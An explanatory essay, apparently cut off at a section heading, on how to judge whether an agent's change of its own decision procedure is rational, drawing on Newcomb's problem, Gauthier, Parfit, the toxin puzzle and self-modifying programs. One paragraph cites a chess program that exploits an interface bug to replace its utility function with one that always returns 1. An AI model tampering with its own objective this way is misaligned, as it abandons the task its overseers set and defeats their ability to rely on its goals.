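# How to judge whether an agent's change of its own decision procedure is rational

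## Decision procedures and agents that can change them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Most of it concerns single choices, such as which treatment to accept or how much to bet. But some agents can also change how they choose. People do it with rules, vows and drugs, and some computer programs do it by editing their own code. Such a change is itself a choice, so one can ask whether it was rational. "Rational" has a narrow sense in this field. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, treats a decision theory as an account of means-ends reasoning, which takes the agent's ends as given, good or bad, and covers only the choice of means.

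### Decision problems and expected utility

A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and a number, called a utility, for each option in each state. The utility measures how much the agent values having chosen that option if the world is in that state. The states must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that exactly one is actual.

Pettigrew's running example is a patient who has one of two illnesses and a choice of two medicines. The patient's current condition has utility 3. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 and does nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 cures Illness 2 but makes Illness 1 worse. After listening to the doctor, the patient is 40% confident of Illness 1 and 60% confident of Illness 2.

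| | Illness 1 (40%) | Illness 2 (60%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

To get an option's expected utility, one multiplies its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. Medicine 1 has an expected utility of (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4, and Medicine 2 has one of (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6, so by this standard the patient should take Medicine 2. If the patient turns out to have Illness 1, they end up at 0, worse off than before, but the choice was still the better one given the information available.

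Under Maximin, an alternative to expected utility, the agent picks the option whose worst case is best. The worst case is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so a patient who follows Maximin takes Medicine 1. Rules like these are decision theories, which Pettigrew formally defines as functions. A decision theory takes a decision problem and the agent's relevant attitudes, such as probabilities, and returns the set of options that are rational for the agent to take.

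### Procedure, policy and theory

A decision procedure is the method by which an agent gets from its information to a choice, and it may be very different from the theory that its choices satisfy. The patient could do the multiplication above, or follow a note on the fridge that reads "Take Medicine 2 unless the probability of Illness 1 is above 43.75%." At that probability both medicines have an expected utility of 5.625, so for this table a patient who follows the note always complies with expected utility theory without computing an expected utility.

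An agent's policy is the full list of what it would do after each possible observation, and its decision procedure is how it arrives at those choices. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, calls the policy the agent's "function" and the procedure its "program". Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot can tell which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. One program could store this policy as a table with an entry for every sequence of observations, which would be infinitely long unless someone capped the length of the sequences. Another could produce the same behaviour with a two-line rule that looks only at the latest observation. Replacing the table with the rule would change the robot's procedure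 without changing any of its choices. Such a change is easy to judge because it affects only speed and memory, whereas a change that alters what the agent would do is harder to judge.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) does not count learning as a change of decision procedure, and this seems right. A program that has played a thousand games of chess plays differently from one that has played ten, but the rule that determines its next move from its whole history may have stayed the same. The paper says this explicitly of Q-learning, a standard algorithm by which programs learn from rewards.

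New beliefs and new goals can also change what an agent does, so they are easy to confuse with a new procedure. Suppose the patient in the example switches to Medicine 1. A new test result may have changed the odds to fifty-fifty, which gives Medicine 1 an expected utility of 6 and Medicine 2 an expected utility of 5. Or the patient may have come to dread getting worse and now assign that outcome −3 instead of 0, which lowers Medicine 2 to 4.8. Or the odds and utilities may be unchanged, and the patient has adopted Maximin. The patient makes the same choice in all three cases, but only adopting Maximin is a change of procedure.

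Everitt and colleagues model changes of policy and changes of goals separately, holding the agent's beliefs fixed in both. Their example of a changed goal is a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it gains nothing by playing well. They also point out that every policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has changed its goals or its way of pursuing them. The observer also needs to know something about how the agent works or what it was trying to achieve.

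### Self-modification

Self-modification is an act by which an agent changes the decision procedure it will use later. The agent's successor is either the agent after the change or a new agent built to replace it.

Programs are the clearest examples of agents that can change their own decision procedures. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on tests instead. It edits the repository that holds its own code, and the surrounding system evaluates the new version. Later versions are built from parents picked from an archive of earlier ones. The agent cannot change the language model that powers it or the process that picks the parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic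 Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several similar agents, including Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools at runtime. Everitt and colleagues use a broader notion of self-modification, under which a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, since its later choices will be different.

People have cruder means of changing how they decide. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses a robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. The robber can see that threats no longer move the man, so there is no point in making them.

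Less dramatic cases come from what the economist Thomas Schelling called self-command. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes acts, such as smoking, procrastinating and panicking, about which a person's preferences at the time of acting differ from her earlier ones. Someone who expects this can take precautions, but not every precaution is self-modification. Throwing out her cigarettes changes her later options. She changes her decision procedure if she adopts a rule of never smoking indoors and from then on consults the rule instead of weighing each cigarette on its merits.

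### Newcomb's problem

In the medicine table, the probability of each illness is the same whichever medicine the patient takes, but often a state's probability depends on the option chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility must therefore be allowed to vary with the act. However, an act may cause a state or merely be evidence of it, and decision theorists disagree over which connection should count.

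Newcomb's problem separates the two. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent stands before a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million in that box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this, and the predictor has gone.

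| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, treating the act itself as evidence about the state of the world. Given that the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box contains the million, so the expected value is (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000. Given that it takes both, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value is (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box.

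Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Her choice cannot change what is in the box. If q is the probability that the box already contains the million, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any q. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

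Other cases seem to favor CDT. In one, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, but abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent who enjoys smoking still abstains, which most people find silly, while a CDT agent smokes. How closely Newcomb's problem resembles such cases is still disputed, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) approaches the question through a series of variants on the lesion case.

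A CDT agent's choice also depends on what she believes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, she should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled or left empty, so CDT may favour taking one box. With the payoffs above, a probability of roughly one in a thousand would be enough if the simulated agent cares about what the real one wins. An observer might mistake this change of belief for a switch to EDT.

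Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has the agent choose what she would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation she is in. In the standard Newcomb problem, she takes one box, as an EDT agent does. Their choices differ if both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who can see the million learns nothing more from her choice, so she takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this will rarely have put the million there. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the EDT agent's expected winnings in this variant at $11,000.

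### What a verdict can be about

When an agent changes its decision procedure, we can separately judge whether the switch, the new procedure, and the choices it later produces are rational. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts a story from Parfit that shows how these judgments can differ. Tom carries out his threats whatever the cost to himself, and others can see that he is like this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. To avoid a repeat, Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats whatever the cost, and others can see this too. Tom sees it the next day and leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental glitch and makes the threat anyway. Joe ignores it, and the bomb goes off.

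Suppose, using invented numbers, that shining the shoes once does Joe 1 unit of harm and being blown up does him 50,000. Suppose also that without the pill Tom would demand a shine every day for 1,000 days, and that the chance of a glitch over the whole period is 1%. Joe's total harm without the pill is then 1,000, and his expected harm with it is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500. So if the only choice is between the pill and no pill, taking it is the right thing to do. On the day of the glitch, though, giving in would do him 1 unit of harm and refusing does him 50,000, so refusing, judged by its own consequences, is about as bad a choice as Joe could make.

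The procedure itself is better than the one it replaced by 500, but a commenter on Chappell's post pointed out that Joe would do better still to ignore all threats except those that plainly come from a glitch, since that exception would not encourage Tom to make more threats. On the same numbers, that procedure has an expected cost of 0.01. If nobody sells a pill that instils it, Joe did nothing wrong in taking the one he could get, because the act of switching has to be compared with the other things the agent could have done at the time, even though the procedure itself can be compared with any other we can describe.

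Other commenters held that only dispositions matter, because actions never arise from anything else, or that Joe's last refusal was not really a decision. Whether a good switch can make the later choices rational is a separate question. Even those who think it can must distinguish the verdict on the switch from the verdict on the later choices, because their claim is about how the two are related.

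The dispute over Newcomb's problem may be partly about whether acts or decision theories are being judged. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, asks the reader to treat the problem as an experiment and say what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. If she varies the decision theory people use, the predictions change too, and those whose theory leads them to take one box tend to get the million. Both results follow from the description of the case, and a defender of CDT can accept both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia article notes, such a defender can also hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box (in time for the predictor to notice it) but still irrational to take one box.

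Someone judging a change of procedure should therefore first settle which of these things they are judging. The next questions are whether good results are enough to make it rational and, so far as results matter, from what moment to count them. The judge then has to forecast what the changed agent will do and score that by the agent's current goals. After that, the judge should ask whether the procedure would choose itself, and how far to trust a successor whose choices nobody can work out in advance. The judge should then consider any test results, and finally ask how reliable the verdict is for situations the agent has not yet met.

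## Whether good results make a procedure rational

When an agent does better after changing its decision procedure, hardly anyone objects to concluding that the change was rational, once "does better" has a precise meaning. It is much more controversial to conclude that the choices the new procedure leads to are rational too.

### Expected and actual results

The patient who takes Medicine 2 and turns out to have Illness 1 chose well but was unlucky. Verbeek adds, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, that winning a foolish bet doesn't show that the bettor chose well.

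The same goes for a change of procedure. Suppose a program that schedules deliveries has good evidence that a new routing rule will save 10 hours on 90% of days and waste 50 hours on the other 10%. The expected saving is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 hours a day, so the program should adopt the rule. One bad day is no reason to reconsider, but eight in the first twenty are, because the chance of eight or more would be only about 4 in 10,000 if the forecast were right. At that rate of failure, the rule wastes an average of 14 hours a day, and the program should drop it. But if the evidence did support the forecast, adopting the rule was still rational at the time.

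Actual results are evidence about what to expect, and whether the switch was rational depends on what the agent had reason to expect. If an agent can edit itself, this can differ from what it does expect. For example, a program could raise its expected winnings by setting its estimate of the chance of winning the lottery to 1, but it would be no more likely to win. The judge should therefore use the probabilities that the evidence supported before the change, not those the changed agent reports.

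### Gauthier's argument

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to use good results to show that it is rational even for self-interested people to keep their agreements when breaking them would be to their advantage. He wanted a better answer than Thomas Hobbes had given to the "Foole", Hobbes's character who thought it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he could gain by it.

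He worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people have made an agreement that benefits both and each must decide whether to keep it. The table gives the payoff to the person choosing the row.

| | The other keeps it | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | u'' | 0 |
| Break the agreement | 1 | u' |

The payoff u'' for joint cooperation is larger than the payoff u' for joint defection, and both lie between 0 and 1. Each person gets a higher payoff by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Yet if both break it, each gets u' instead of the u'' they would have got if both had kept it.

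A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest expected utility for herself, so she breaks the agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, and behaves like a straightforward maximiser with everyone else. Gauthier's argument for being a constrained maximiser, and for acting like one, goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent aims at the greatest expected utility for herself.
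2. A disposition to choose in a certain way is therefore rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition.
3. People can see one another's dispositions to some extent, and they cooperate only with those whom they expect to cooperate in return.
4. If they see well enough, a constrained maximiser can expect to do better than a straightforward one, because she gets to take part in agreements that the other misses.
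5. So constrained maximisation is a rational disposition.
6. If a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it.
7. So it is rational to keep an agreement with another constrained maximiser, even when breaking it would pay more.

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh reduces this argument to two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and it is rational to act on it once one has it. Whether the disposition has benefits depends on premise 4, which one can check with arithmetic. Most of the philosophical difficulty comes from premise 6.

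### When constraint pays

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition perfectly, premise 4 would be easy to defend, since constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and never fall for a cheat. Gauthier made the more realistic assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) goes through the derivation of his condition, which uses three probabilities:

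- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for one of her own kind while he sees what she is. She then keeps the agreement and he breaks it.
- r is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximiser.

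Anyone who neither cooperates nor takes part in a one-sided betrayal gets u'. A constrained maximiser meets someone of her own kind with probability r, and with probability p they then cooperate, which raises her payoff from u' to u''. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and with probability q he then takes advantage of her, which lowers her payoff from u' to 0. Her expected utility is therefore

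u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser gets more than u' only if he meets a constrained maximiser and deceives her, which happens with probability rq and raises his payoff to 1. His expected utility is

u' + rq(1 − u').

Constrained maximisation is the better disposition when the first expression is larger than the second. Cancelling u' and dividing through by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

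p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

If u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and r = 1/2, then (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the remaining term is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so p/q must be more than 3. Constrained maximisers must therefore be over three times as likely to recognise each other as to be taken in by a straightforward maximiser. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser 0.40. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the figures are about 0.38 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better.

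With these payoffs the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r, which is harder to meet when constrained maximisers are rarer. The ratio p/q has to be above about 2.1 if they make up 90% of the population, and above 11 if they make up only 10%.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for a single actor who enters a population of people who follow rules and do not choose their dispositions rationally. Gauthier treats r as given in his condition, but if everybody is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. Suppose p/q is 4. Constraint is then the better choice if more than a third of the population are already constrained, and cheating is better if fewer are. People who all reason this way could all end up constrained or all end up cheating, and the condition does not determine which.

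For an agent that can rewrite itself, the value of becoming trustworthy depends on how well others can read its procedure. If its partners can inspect and understand its code, p is close to 1 and q close to 0, and constraint is worthwhile in almost any population that contains some other constrained maximisers. If they can only guess, p and q will be similar, and constraint isn't worthwhile whatever the payoffs, because (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is always greater than 1.

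### Parfit's rational irrationality

If the condition holds and constraint is the best disposition to have, premise 6 implies that the acts it produces are rational too. Parfit (1984) uses the robbery case in *Reasons and Persons* to attack this step. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence can be quite mad. In Parfit's later telling, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them.

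Some invented numbers help separate the two verdicts. Suppose the death of the family counts as −1,000 and the loss of the manuscripts as −10, leaving out the contents of the safe and the beatings. Suppose also that the probability of the robber killing the family is 20% if the man stays sane (the robber might kill them even after getting the safe open, to avoid being caught) and 5% if the man takes the drug. Staying sane then has an expected utility of −200. Taking the drug, with the manuscripts certain to burn, has an expected utility of −50 − 10 = −60, so the man should take it.

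Gauthier replied that the crazy acts also benefit the man, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. If so, the acts would be rational on any view, so Parfit changed the story. The robber now watches the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so he is already convinced, and burning the manuscripts leaves the man 10 worse off and achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational, because it comes from a disposition that was worth having. It would be rational even if the man burned them because he thought it was irrational. This is a very clear objection to premise 6.

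In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) makes the same distinction in general terms, between whether an attitude is rational and whether it is rational to cultivate it.

Gauthier changed his view several times in response to such cases. At first he held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. In Parfit's story of the threat-ignorer, on which the story about Tom and Joe is based, this implies that it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse and die when the fatal threat comes, because becoming a threat-ignorer was a reasonable bet. Gauthier once accepted this awkward consequence. He later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made her life go better, so she need not stick to one that has plainly failed.

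Parfit answered by supposing that the disposition had saved the man's life some time earlier. Acquiring it made his life go better, so the revised view still implies that he should let himself be blown up, even if a rescue party has just landed and would soon free him from the person threatening him. To avoid this, Gauthier could say that a disposition must benefit the agent when she acts on it. But then he loses his argument for keeping promises, because being trustworthy helps an agent while she is negotiating an agreement but may do her no good once the other side has delivered. If she can break her promise quickly and in secret, a disposition to break it is the best one to have at that moment.

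Parfit thinks that being unable to get rid of a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on it. If the threat-ignorer cannot bring himself to give in, that may protect him from some kinds of criticism, but his refusal can still be irrational. The same is true of a program that has locked itself into a rule. There may have been excellent reasons for the lock, and the lock explains why the program follows the rule today, but following it today may still be a bad idea.

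There is also a problem with the way Gauthier originally got from the usual theory of self-interest to his own. He started from the view that an act is rational if it is expectably best for the agent, argued that it would be best for her to believe his theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan. If the usual theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because they contradict each other. If the usual theory is false, it doesn't matter what it would have us believe. Gauthier later dropped this route, but the objection still applies to any agent that takes "my present theory recommends adopting this one" as proof that the new theory is correct. (Whether a theory should at least recommend itself is a different matter.)

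### The toxin puzzle

The robbery makes Gauthier's view look bad partly because the acts are so extreme. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a milder test. A millionaire offers someone a million dollars if she intends tonight to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day or so but do no lasting harm. She would be paid for the intention alone, before the time came to drink. The millionaire can tell whether the intention is real, and Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant it.

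Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000 to her, and not forming the intention is worth nothing. Intending to drink and then pouring the toxin away would be worth the full million, but she cannot intend to drink if she knows she will pour it away. Tomorrow, drinking will only make her ill. If she can foresee that she will pour the toxin away for that reason, she can't form the intention tonight, and she doesn't get the million.

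On Gauthier's original view she should drink, because the disposition to carry out such plans earns her $999,000 and drinking expresses that disposition. On Parfit's view she should get herself to intend to drink if she can, but drinking would be irrational. Gauthier has a reply here that he lacked in the robbery case. He thinks that people cannot intend to do what they believe would be irrational, so an agent who agrees with Parfit that drinking would be irrational will not get the money. Discussing the same claim in connection with nuclear deterrence, Parfit allows that it might often be true and that we might need drugs or hypnosis to form such intentions. But he points out that it may be just as hard to make oneself believe Gauthier's theory for the sake of the benefits.

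Unlike most people, an agent that can rewrite its own code can, if the rules allow it, install an instruction to drink tomorrow, whatever it thinks about the merits of drinking. But it can usually rewrite itself again in the morning. Once it has the money, it has good reason to delete the instruction, and a millionaire who understands this will not pay. So an agent that follows Parfit needs a way to stop itself from undoing the change. An agent that follows Gauthier doesn't, provided it really regards drinking as rational. This practical advantage is about the strongest point in favor of Gauthier's view, though it is a reason to want to be such an agent rather than a reason to think that drinking is rational.

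Gauthier's later work offers a compromise, which Greene describes as carrying out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than one would have been without ever committing to it. This permits drinking the toxin, which leaves the drinker $999,000 ahead, but it usually rules out carrying out a threat to retaliate. Suppose a country loses 100 if it is attacked and another 100 if it retaliates, and a credible threat of retaliation cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 5%. Making the threat reduces the expected loss from 50 to 0.05 × 200 = 10. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating brings the loss to 200, which is worse than if the country had never made the threat. The compromise therefore rules out retaliation, so nobody who knows that the country accepts it will believe the threat. As Greene notes, the compromise keeps the benefits of assurances but gives up those of threats, which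 is an odd result for a view that began by judging dispositions by their results.

### Does a predictor reward irrationality?

Newcomb's problem raises the same issue without any earlier promise or plan. Agents who take one box usually end up much richer, which seems to be evidence that taking one box is rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two founders of causal decision theory, replied that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to act irrationally, those people will get rich. Their wealth comes from how the predictor hands out money and does not make the act rational.

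Greene thinks this reply must be stated carefully, because the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to take one box, without checking whether they are irrational. Someone who misunderstood the rules would get the million if the mistake led her to take one box, but would find the opaque box empty if it led her to take both. Gibbard and Harper can therefore say only that the predictor rewards a choice they consider irrational for other reasons. Greene reads them as saying no more than that, and he thinks defenders of CDT should accept that rational agents do worse in this problem.

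In some problems, agents are punished for reasoning in a particular way. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, that is no objection to CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't discredited by doing worse than a placebo in a trial where someone poisoned all the patients who received it. Greene excludes such cases from the comparison by requiring that the conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. This is close to requiring that the problem be fair, and Newcomb's problem meets Greene's requirement.

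The toxin puzzle is closer to a borderline case, because the millionaire pays the agent for a state of mind, the intention to drink the toxin. But if she can have that intention only if she would actually drink, he is in effect paying for what she would do, and the case looks a lot like a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent can see that she already has the million and must decide whether to give up something small for no further gain.

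### Testing decision theories as one tests medicines

Greene proposes evaluating decision theories the way a pharmacist evaluates drugs. The pharmacist gives the drug to one group and not to another, holds everything else fixed, and compares how they do, rather than starting from axioms about what a good drug must be like. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification comes from such comparisons.

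The trials are thought experiments. We first describe the agent's beliefs about the situation in as much detail as the problem needs. We then imagine a world where those beliefs are accurate, so that nobody does badly because of a false belief, and work out how agents with different theories would do on average. For example, if an agent believes that a predictor is 99% reliable, the predictor in the trial gets 99% of cases right. Greene also assumes that the agents have unlimited time and computing power, unless the aim is to find a good theory for limited agents.

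In Newcomb's problem, agents whose theory recommends taking one box do far better than the rest. In the smoking lesion case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so abstainers in the trial get cancer as often as smokers and only miss the pleasure of smoking. EDT, on the standard formulation, recommends abstaining, so it does worse in this trial. It also does badly in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Greene concludes that EDT's success in the original Newcomb problem does not generalise, and that the best theory would recommend taking one box in both versions and smoking in the lesion case.

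Greene finds a precedent in Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, as Greene presents it, each should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads". If nine in ten do, two strangers match with probability (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%. Schelling thought that in this game a rule that works better than chance is rational, whatever the reason it works.

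Greene argues that success in such trials determines what is *rational*, not just what is profitable. Bad luck, false beliefs and lack of ability can all stop an agent from getting what she wants, but Greene thinks it would be odd if her rationality did so too. On this view, once we have equalised everything else, whoever does best is the most rational. Someone who shares Parfit's view will reject the premise that rationality doesn't hold an agent back, since being rational looks like a handicap in the robbery. So the medicine analogy makes Gauthier's idea much more precise but doesn't independently prove it.

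Greene's version handles the robbery better than Gauthier's did. The drug gave the man the best disposition available to him that evening, so Gauthier had to approve of everything that came with it. But a trial of decision theories can include one that tells him to ignore the threat and otherwise behave sensibly. If the robber responds only to whether threats will work, an agent with that theory does as well against the robber as the drugged man did and also keeps his manuscripts, so the trial doesn't support burning them. If the robber would leave only a madman alone, he is responding to how the agent reasons, and the case is not fair.

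The proposal suggests a fairly clear procedure for a self-modifying agent: list the candidate successors, specify the problems they are likely to face, calculate the average result for each, and adopt the successor with the best average. Greene says that a trial for limited agents should include their actual abilities and time limits, so a theory that gives perfect answers too late will lose. The result depends on which problems go into the trial and how heavily each counts. Greene suspects that no theory does best on all of them, and Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue that "winning" gives little guidance.

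### Success as necessary and as sufficient

Gauthier's and Greene's proposals share a general idea that the philosopher Edward McClennen called "pragmatic foundationalism". Verbeek splits it into two claims. The first is that a procedure must produce successful choices to be the correct one (success is necessary), and the second is that producing them is enough to make it rational (success is sufficient). He rejects both claims, and his most useful example is about someone who makes two choices in a row.

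An agent can take lottery B now, or wait and then choose between lotteries A and C. What each lottery pays depends on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely they are. She therefore tries to minimise her largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got given the event that occurred.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret |
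|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 |

When all three options are available, she prefers A, so she waits. Once B is gone, she compares only A and C. A's largest regret is still $8, but C's has dropped to $6 because the $10 that B would have paid in Event 1 no longer counts. So she now prefers C, which looked worst at the start.

She can plan in three ways. A myopic agent waits, changes her mind and ends up with C. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes B straight away. A resolute agent waits, chooses A as planned and ignores her new preference for C. Being resolute gives the best result by her initial preferences, so a pragmatic foundationalist will conclude that it is the rational way to plan.

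Verbeek objects that it isn't clear that A is the best outcome. When she compares the options two at a time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so none is best until somebody says which comparison counts. He thinks the comparison of all three should count in her case, because a person who cares about regret should care about the options she has already given up. She should therefore be resolute. Other agents whose preferences shift in the same pattern should plan differently. Someone who is tempted to try an addictive drug once, but can foresee that he won't stop, should be sophisticated and abstain. A boy who can't stand girls, but expects to feel differently in a year or two, would do better to be myopic and let the change happen than to enrol in an all-male boarding school to protect himself from it.

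If this is right, success is not enough to pick out a procedure, because in each of these cases we need to know more about the agent before we can say what success would be. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself can face the same problem. If its standard for the best successor depends on which options are still open, it can judge one successor best before the rewrite and another best halfway through.

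Another objection comes from the philosopher David Velleman. Choosing a procedure because it is successful is itself a choice, which also needs a procedure, and using success as the criterion for that choice assumes what was in question. Verbeek hesitates to endorse this objection because he thinks it works only against someone who regards accepting a procedure as a kind of belief, to be assessed for its truth. A pragmatist accepts a procedure because of its good results, and will not think she has begged the question. But in the toxin puzzle, the resolute agent does well partly because merely having the procedure earns money. The pragmatist has to count that money in the procedure's favor, while someone who thinks there is a correct answer to how one ought to choose will say that being paid to accept an answer is no evidence for it.

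Verbeek argues that a good procedure of choice aims at success but sometimes fails, just as a good method of forming beliefs aims at truth but sometimes leads to a false belief, which may still have been rational. Actual success is therefore not necessary. But he also says that one should not follow a procedure that one knows will fail, and that a justified belief in success is necessary. This is nearly the same as requiring expected success, so a weaker requirement of success remains. A judge can reject a change of procedure because the agent had no good reason to expect it to help, but having such a reason does not show that the new procedure is the correct one.

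### Rationality at a moment

Brian Hedden's time-slice view, published in the 2010s, goes further than any of these objections to Gauthier. According to Hedden, what it is rational for a person to believe, want or do at a given time depends directly only on her state of mind at that time. Her past and future attitudes matter only in the way that other people's do. She can have opinions about them, use them as evidence or try to influence them, but she need not conform to them just because they are hers.

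A bad overall result doesn't prove that any of the choices leading to it was irrational. Two straightforward maximisers in a Prisoner's Dilemma each end up with less utility than they could both have had, yet many decision theorists would say that each of them chose rationally. On Hedden's view, the same can be true of a single person's Monday self and Tuesday self. In the toxin puzzle, someone who pours the vial away is perfectly rational, even though she would have been a million dollars richer if she had been a different sort of person.

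Results still matter on this view, because an agent can care now about what happens in ten years and choose accordingly. In Verbeek's example, an agent at the first choice should treat her later switch to C like a predictable move by somebody else, and so take B. She should also rewrite her own procedure if that is the act with the best prospects. Her successor is then in the position of a new person. The good forecast that led to its creation does not make its choices rational, and no earlier decision obliges it to carry out her plan. If she wants the plan carried out, she should build a successor that will have its own reasons to do so, such as wanting to. On Hedden's view, as on Parfit's, the man in the robbery case was right to take the drug, but it is irrational for him to burn his manuscripts while he still loves them.

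A theory that judges each change only by the agent's preferences at the time gives very little basis for criticizing an agent that keeps changing its mind. Imagine a program that prefers one procedure on odd days and another on even days, and pays a fee of 1 to switch every night. After a year it has lost 365 and gained nothing. If it foresees this, it may have reason each day to block the next switch. But if it can't block it, every switch may be rational by the program's preferences at the time. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong with the program as a whole, and the theory can't account for that complaint because it assesses only individual moments.

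Stating the complaint in terms of results is harder than it looks, however, as Thoma (2017) argues about temptation in *Advice for the Steady*. A common argument for resisting temptation is that agents who stick to their plans do better by their own standards. Thoma replies that this argument fails if success is measured by an agent's preferences, since a tempted agent prefers to give in. It can succeed if success is measured by something more basic, such as the desires that her preferences are supposed to reflect. But then, except in a special case, the argument doesn't need to appeal to the benefits of being steadfast. If a smoker's craving misrepresents what she most wants, refusing the cigarette is already the best way to get what she wants. Thoma thinks that the usual requirements of decision theory, such as acting on one's preferences and keeping them free of cycles, bind only agents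 who also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time. By the standard of more basic desires, paying the fee every night can still be irrational, because the program loses something it wants and gains nothing. But that alone doesn't show that the program must settle on one preference, since it could also avoid the loss by sometimes not acting on the preference it has. Only a desire for stable dispositions would count against doing that.

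## The moment from which results are counted

Even someone who thinks that only results matter has to decide when to start counting them. A change of procedure can be a large gain if we count from Monday and a loss if we count from Tuesday, even though the agent wants the same things on both days.

### The same rewrite before and after the prediction

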